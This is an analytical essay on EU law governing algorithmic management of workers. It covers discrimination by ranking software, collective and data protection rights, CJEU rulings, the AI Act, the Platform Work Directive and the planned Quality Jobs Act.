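The employer could first dispute the comparison. Perhaps many of the carers joined recently and the ranking rewards experience, or perhaps they did not want the popular shifts. If the court still presumes discrimination, the employer could argue that it rewards availability because it needs enough staff on Saturday evenings. This is probably a legitimate aim, whereas Kelly-Lyth doubts that saving money alone would be enough. The worker could reply that a less harmful ranking would achieve the same aim, for example one that compares attendance with each person's contracted hours.

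The employer might also say that the ranking accurately predicts who will perform well. Aloisi thinks this defence would barely pass the tests of appropriateness and necessity. Kelly-Lyth is less certain. She discusses the legal scholar Philipp Hacker's argument that an accurate program would be easy to justify because there is usually no equally effective human alternative. She answers that a program may be accurate only at predicting whom biased managers will promote, and that courts should ask why the features it rewards matter for the job. But she accepts that existing case law may not require employers to explain this.

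She also thinks a court would probably accept a biased tool if it is appropriate, the least biased available and clearly less biased than the managers it replaced. Aloisi's confidence therefore depends on judges examining accuracy more strictly than they have had to so far.

### Groups the law does not recognise

Software can sort people by traits that no protected ground covers. Aloisi mentions a hiring program that might mark down applicants with an outdated browser because it infers that they are using a public library in a certain neighbourhood. EU equality law covers ethnic origin, but not browsers, education or location. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights has a longer list of grounds introduced by "such as", which suggests that courts could add others. The CJEU has been reluctant to do so, and declined to add sickness in *Chacón Navas* (2006) and obesity in *FOA* (2014), although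 either may lead to a disability, which is a protected ground.

Aloisi replies that the Court has been more flexible about who can rely on the existing grounds. Besides *Coleman*, he cites *CHEZ* (2015), in which a Bulgarian electricity company had placed its meters unusually high in a district where many Roma lived. The claimant worked in the district but was not Roma, and the Court held that she could still rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination. An applicant of any ethnic origin could make a similar argument if a program marks her down for a postcode closely associated with a particular ethnic group. The ruling may also help people whom the software has wrongly placed in a protected group.

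This solves only part of the problem. Coleman's claim depended on her son's disability, and the claim in *CHEZ* on the district's association with Roma people, so neither ruling helps an applicant who loses points for an old browser if the browser indicates only a low income. Combinations of traits can also cause difficulty, for example when a ranking harms older women but not women or older people in general. Palmirotta (2024), in *United we stand, divided we fall*, notes that EU law did not define such "intersectional" discrimination until a 2023 directive defined it as discrimination based on a combination of sex and another protected ground.

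Many workers will never discover that they have a claim. A low-ranked worker may not know which group the software put her in. Palmirotta points out that equality law mostly relies on victims to go to court after the harm, and that some stay silent because they fear retaliation. Kelly-Lyth wrote in 2023 that cases about algorithmic discrimination were still rare. She sees lack of access to evidence as the main obstacle, and wants the law to require employers to publish information about their systems in a standard format.

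The impact assessment could help fill this gap, but Aloisi admits that it can also help the employer. A company can use the assessment to record that it knew a neutral rule might harm some groups, had a legitimate reason for the rule and tested how well it worked. It can then cite this record in court to justify the rule. Aloisi replies that merely claiming to have prevented bias is not enough, and that judges should examine whether the rule was necessary and proportionate. An employer that has honestly looked for a fairer system and found none arguably deserves to benefit from its record. But a company can also submit only the assessments that support its case, unless a court or regulator demands the others.

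## Why does he think workers must use these rights together?

The part-time worker in the warehouse could not prove discrimination from her own data, because her score showed no pattern until she could compare it with her colleagues' scores. Aloisi thinks this difficulty follows from the nature of workplace data, which he calls "relational", an idea he takes from the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen.

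### The limits of one worker's data

An employer learns little from knowing that one worker packs 95 boxes an hour. The figure becomes useful once a program compares it with everyone else's, sorts the staff into groups and predicts who will do well. Her rank can fall because her colleagues have sped up, even if her own work hasn't changed. The program may also use patterns in her colleagues' records to guess whether she is about to resign, although she has told her employer nothing.

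Individual rights don't fit this problem well. If the system recorded a shift she worked as an absence, she can on her own get the error corrected. But if all her data are accurate and the ranking still puts carers at the bottom, she has nothing to correct. If she complains and her manager gives her back her Saturdays, a colleague loses a good shift, because there are no more of them to go around, and the ranking doesn't change.

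This shows that an effective remedy has to change the rule for everyone, but a court or regulator could order that change, so it need not come from a union. Aloisi relies on representatives for practical reasons. Representatives remain after temporary workers leave, can put the same question to many people, and are harder for an employer to retaliate against than someone who complains alone.

He says little about conflicts between workers. In the invented warehouse, 106 of the 200 workers had first choice of shifts, and that majority might well vote to keep the ranking. Their representatives could then sign an agreement that leaves the carers no better off. Workers therefore need both individual and collective rights. EU equality law also applies to collective agreements, so a carer could still challenge this one.

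### Bargaining, evidence and lawsuits

Aloisi wants representatives involved before the employer installs algorithmic management software. An agreement for one company or a whole industry can limit what data the software collects and provide for inspections, corrections and deletion. Europe's main employer and union federations accepted some general principles in a 2020 framework agreement on digitalisation, including human control over AI and a worker's right to object and ask for human intervention. But the federations left their national members to implement the agreement, so a worker cannot normally sue to enforce it.

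Once a system is running, works councils and unions can collect what individual workers have found out about it and compare the results over time. Aloisi likens these bodies to "data clearing houses". He thinks they matter most where contracts are short and teams are scattered, because workers there have little chance to share what they have learned.

If the evidence points to a violation, the union can also go to court. Gaudio (2024), in *Litigating the Algorithmic Boss in the EU*, makes the fullest case for such lawsuits. He describes a "justice gap" between the rights workers have on paper and those they can enforce. Opaque software widens the gap because workers may not notice a violation and, if they do, struggle to prove it. He adds that opacity can also harm employers, since some would not have bought a system if they had understood its effects on staff.

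Unions have tried several ways to close the gap. They have backed individual claimants, as in the Uber and Ola cases, and sued in their own name, as in Bologna. They have also gone to data protection authorities. Gaudio reports that a Norwegian authority found a violation after a union complaint, and that UNI Global, an international union federation, worked with the privacy group noyb on complaints against Amazon. The Amazon complaints differ from most other litigation over opaque or biased systems, which has involved platforms.

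Gaudio expects unions to be selective about suing, because earlier research shows that they tend to litigate when a case serves a wider strategy. He thinks these cases can serve one, since a lawsuit can bring workers together and give the union leverage in negotiations, and an employer that fears another lawsuit may comply in advance. Aloisi likewise believes that union cases deter employers more than individual claims do. Deliveroo had already dropped its ranking when the Bologna court ruled. That is consistent with this view, but we cannot tell from one case why a company changed its system.

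### Which rights does the law guarantee?

The rights that Aloisi combines differ greatly in strength, and several exist only where a member state has chosen to create them.

| Rule | What it provides | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 2002/14/EC | Information and consultation on decisions likely to change work organisation substantially | Every member state, but not for the smallest employers |
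| GDPR, Article 35(9) | The employer seeks the views of workers or their representatives during an impact assessment | Everywhere, but only "where appropriate" |
| GDPR, Article 80(1) | A qualifying non-profit body can complain or sue for a worker who asks it to | Everywhere, though claims for compensation depend on national law |
| GDPR, Article 80(2) | Such a body can act without a worker's request | Only where national law allows it |
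| GDPR, Article 88 | More specific data protection rules for employment, in laws or collective agreements | Optional for member states |
| German codetermination | The works council must agree to technology that can monitor staff | Workplaces with a works council |
| Italian Workers' Statute | Equipment that allows remote monitoring needs a union agreement or official permission | Italy |
| Spanish Workers' Statute | Representatives give an opinion on new monitoring systems and receive the parameters of algorithms that affect working conditions | Companies with worker representatives |

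The 2002 directive is the broadest of these rules, but it does not mention software. An employer could argue that an update to its scheduling program is not a "substantial" change. Member states may also limit the directive to companies with at least 50 employees or to workplaces with at least 20. Where the directive applies, the employer must give reasons for its response to the representatives' opinion and consult them with the aim of reaching an agreement, but it can go ahead without one.

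A German works council has more power. If it refuses to agree to a system, the employer cannot install it without taking the dispute to a conciliation committee, which can impose a compromise. In Italy, an employer that cannot reach a deal with the unions can ask the labour inspectorate for permission instead. Italian law also exempts tools that employees use to do their work from this requirement. The exemption is likely to cause disputes, because the same phone app can give a worker her instructions and record how fast she follows them.

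Spain introduced its rule on algorithms in a 2021 decree on delivery riders, but the rule covers companies in general. They must tell workers' representatives about the parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms that affect working conditions or access to jobs. In the warehouse, the representatives could learn, without waiting for anyone to make an access request, that average hours count in the ranking. But the rule gives them no veto and does not require the company to show how the ranking has affected different groups.

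Aloisi is too optimistic about two GDPR provisions. He hopes that employers will turn the impact assessment into a "participatory phase" by including workers' representatives, but Article 35(9) lets employers argue that seeking the representatives' views was not appropriate. Under regulators' guidance, an employer that departs from the views it receives should record why. He also writes that unions can bring data protection claims without a worker's mandate, but under Article 80 this depends on national law. A union must also be active in protecting people's data rights, which some may find hard to show.

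EU equality directives require member states to let organisations with a legitimate interest support a victim of discrimination, or act for her with her approval. Aloisi notes that in several countries unions can also sue when no individual victim has come forward. This helps in cases about hiring software, because people who never saw a vacancy cannot complain about it.

### The Italian orders and Article 88

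In summer 2021 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, fined the Italian subsidiaries of two delivery platforms, Glovo and Deliveroo, about €2.6 million and €2.5 million respectively. It found, among other violations, that the companies had not properly explained to riders how the systems managing them worked. In Glovo's case it also objected that riders had no adequate way to get a human to review the system's decisions.

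The orders matter to Aloisi because the Garante combined data protection law with labour law. It read the GDPR's requirement of lawful processing, together with Article 88, as referring to the Workers' Statute. An employer that installs monitoring technology without the union agreement or permission required by the statute can therefore also violate the GDPR. This gives a labour law procedure the backing of a regulator that can investigate and impose heavy fines. Other countries can copy the approach only if their own law contains a similar procedure.

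The EU's Court of Justice has since limited what states and unions can do under Article 88. In a 2023 case (C-34/21), teachers' representatives in the German state of Hesse objected to the live-streaming of lessons without the teachers' consent. The state relied on a law that allowed employers to process data when necessary for the employment relationship. The Court held that a rule under Article 88 must add something specific to employment, not just repeat the GDPR's general conditions, and must include suitable measures to protect workers' dignity, interests and fundamental rights. National courts must disregard a rule that fails this test unless it has another valid basis in the GDPR. The Italian procedure will probably pass, because it restricts the purposes of monitoring and adds a check before monitoring starts.

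In the second case (C-65/23, decided in December 2024), a German company had moved employees' data to its American parent's servers to test Workday, a cloud-based personnel system. An agreement with the works council covered the test. The Court held that such collective agreements must also comply with the GDPR's general rules, including the requirement that processing be necessary, and that judges can fully review whether they do. Representatives can therefore add to workers' existing protections but cannot waive them. The ruling makes these agreements less attractive to employers, because they no longer offer much protection against a lawsuit.

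### Does participation work?

Aloisi argues that involving workers is also good for business because it leads to better measurements and less gaming of the system. He cites a survey in which half of the union members felt that better consultation would make technology more effective. This is weak evidence, since it is the opinion of people who already believe in collective action.

An OECD experiment tests the idea more directly. Milanez, in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (2025), took a simulated algorithmic management system to three German manufacturing firms. The researchers could alter the simulation in ways that affected productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed how to design the system. They agreed on a design that, in their view, kept the productivity gains and improved the jobs.

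Aloisi and De Stefano cite this as a finding that consultation "preserved productivity gains while improving job quality". That overstates the result, because the participants judged a simulation and nobody measured output or working conditions after a real system had gone into use. All the firms were in Germany, where managers are used to dealing with works councils that can block monitoring technology. The experiment shows that the two sides can find a compromise under these conditions, but not that an employer would look for one without that pressure. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* recommends studies with more participants, sectors and countries.

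Other research also suggests that consultation helps only when workers have real power. TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* points to evidence from Nordic countries that the tools do less harm where workers have substantial influence over company decisions. TUAC represents trade unions at the OECD, so it has an interest in this conclusion. In *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management*, written for the International Labour Organization, Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues (2025) find that social dialogue is more effective where employers face limits on "exit", where workers have support for a collective voice and where unions include all groups of workers. For example, a call centre operator that can move its work to a non-union contractor has less reason to compromise.

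### Workplaces without strong representatives

Many workers have no union or works council, or only a weak one, which is a serious problem for Aloisi's proposal. He acknowledges that workplace institutions have lost force and that collective rights are hard to exercise in fragmented labour markets, but he does not explain how workers in those markets could use his strategy. TUAC accepts that too many workers lack collective bargaining coverage, and wants governments to make it easier to form unions.

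Even where employers consult, they may not be asking the people whom the software manages. In the OECD's survey of employers, 63 per cent of firms said they consulted workers, but TUAC notes that they mainly consulted managers. Consultation may also come too late. Ponce Del Castillo (2026), in *Algorithmic Management*, points out that key parameters are often fixed "upstream", for instance by the company that supplies the software. A works council that first sees the product just before the employer switches it on may be able to discuss only its effects.

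Litigation and regulators can fill part of the gap. A union can sometimes sue a company where it has few members, and the Garante did not need a works council to act against the delivery platforms. But neither litigation nor regulators give workers a role in designing a system. Workers without representatives therefore lose the preventive part of Aloisi's proposal, which he emphasizes most, and have to rely on the individual rights he considers insufficient.

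### Did the AI Act weaken national law?

In 2022 Aloisi feared that the AI Act would make matters worse. The draft rested on the EU's power to harmonise rules for the internal market, so a court might have treated it as the maximum protection member states could offer, and national codetermination rules as obstacles to trade in AI systems. Platform workers would then have gained protection from their own directive while other workers lost some.

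The adopted text removes most of this danger. Under Article 2(11), member states may keep or introduce laws that protect workers better when employers use AI, and may allow more favourable collective agreements. A German works council therefore keeps its right to refuse. But the article only permits stronger national rules, so it doesn't help workers in countries that have none.

Article 26(7) also requires employers in every member state to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. High-risk systems include many of those used for hiring, promotion, dismissal, task allocation and monitoring. The article does not require employers to consult anyone, and it does not cover a rota program that falls outside the Act's definition of AI.

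The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these high-risk duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for employment systems, so employers may not yet have a duty to inform workers under the Act.

### Stronger rules for platforms

The Platform Work Directive gives workers' representatives more rights. The European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* describes the directive's transparency duties as the EU's first for algorithms. Platforms must inform and consult representatives about decisions likely to introduce automated monitoring or decision-making systems, or to substantially change how these systems are used. This removes the doubt under the 2002 directive about whether employers had to inform and consult representatives about new software. Platforms must also evaluate the effects of their systems at least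 every two years and involve representatives in the evaluation.

Representatives may choose an expert to help them examine a system and form an opinion. If the platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it must pay for the expert, provided the cost is proportionate. This is a practical answer to the complaint that unions cannot understand the software.

The directive also requires platforms to give workers, who may never meet, a way to contact one another and their representatives privately. However, the right to consultation covers only platform workers with an employment relationship. A self-employed courier has most of the directive's individual rights concerning algorithmic management, but her representatives have no equivalent right to be consulted before the platform changes the algorithm. Most member states have yet to put any of these rules into national law.

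### From consultation to bargaining

By November 2026 Aloisi wanted more than better use of existing law. In an article that month, he and De Stefano argue that workers gain no real influence when an employer tells them about a system shortly before installing it. They want collective bargaining to cover both the introduction of a system and its design. Bargaining aims at an agreement that binds both sides, whereas after a consultation the employer still decides alone.

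They also argue that privacy law has the wrong purpose for this task. A system can comply with the GDPR and still set unreasonable targets or unfair shifts. They cite a Eurofound study that associates algorithmic performance monitoring with exhaustion, job strain and conflict between work and family. The association does not prove that monitoring causes the strain, since demanding employers may also be more likely to monitor, but a worker could not remedy these harms by obtaining her data.

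Their solution is the Quality Jobs Act, a planned EU law that would set minimum rights across all sectors and for all algorithmic management tools, whether or not they use AI. They want employers to assess the tools' risks to health, equality, autonomy and collective rights before and during use. They also want the law to ban intrusive surveillance and the monitoring of union activity, guarantee independent human review and require employers to suspend harmful systems. They argue that employers should stay responsible for software they buy, and that vendors should answer for its flaws.

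The plan has political support. In December 2025 the European Parliament adopted a resolution, *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, recommending legislation to the Commission. The Commission has also consulted unions and employers, first in December 2025 and January 2026, then from July to September 2026. The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists algorithmic management as one of five areas, alongside health and safety, subcontracting, the digital and green transitions, and enforcement. On algorithmic management, the Commission aims to make automated decisions more transparent and "human-centred" and to protect employees from excessive monitoring.

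The European Commission had not yet published its proposal for the Quality Jobs Act on 1 December 2026. That day, 800 workers rallied outside its headquarters to demand a strong one, according to EFBWW, the European federation of building workers' unions. Aloisi and De Stefano report that Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission vice-president in charge, hoped for adoption in early December. The law firm DLA Piper notes in *The EU Quality Jobs Act* that the Commission had not confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several laws. Nobody outside the Commission can therefore say with confidence whether the proposal will include bargaining rights.

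Employers want a lighter law. In *Competitiveness and quality jobs go hand in hand?*, Lilliehöök sets out the position of the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise, which asks the Commission to focus on simplification and competitiveness and to respect national labour market models. The last point has some force, because Swedish unions and employers settle many questions themselves that other countries leave to legislation, and detailed EU rules could leave them less to negotiate. In 2022, Aloisi similarly feared that the AI Act would displace stronger national arrangements. A minimum standard that lets unions and employers agree on something better would meet much of this objection, although it would still add costs for companies that now do less.

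The EU treaties also complicate the bargaining proposal. They exclude the right to strike from the EU's powers over social policy, and under those powers the EU can legislate on codetermination only if all member states agree. A law on risk assessments or working conditions can usually pass by qualified majority. The Commission will therefore find it easier to propose stronger consultation than a veto like the one German works councils have.
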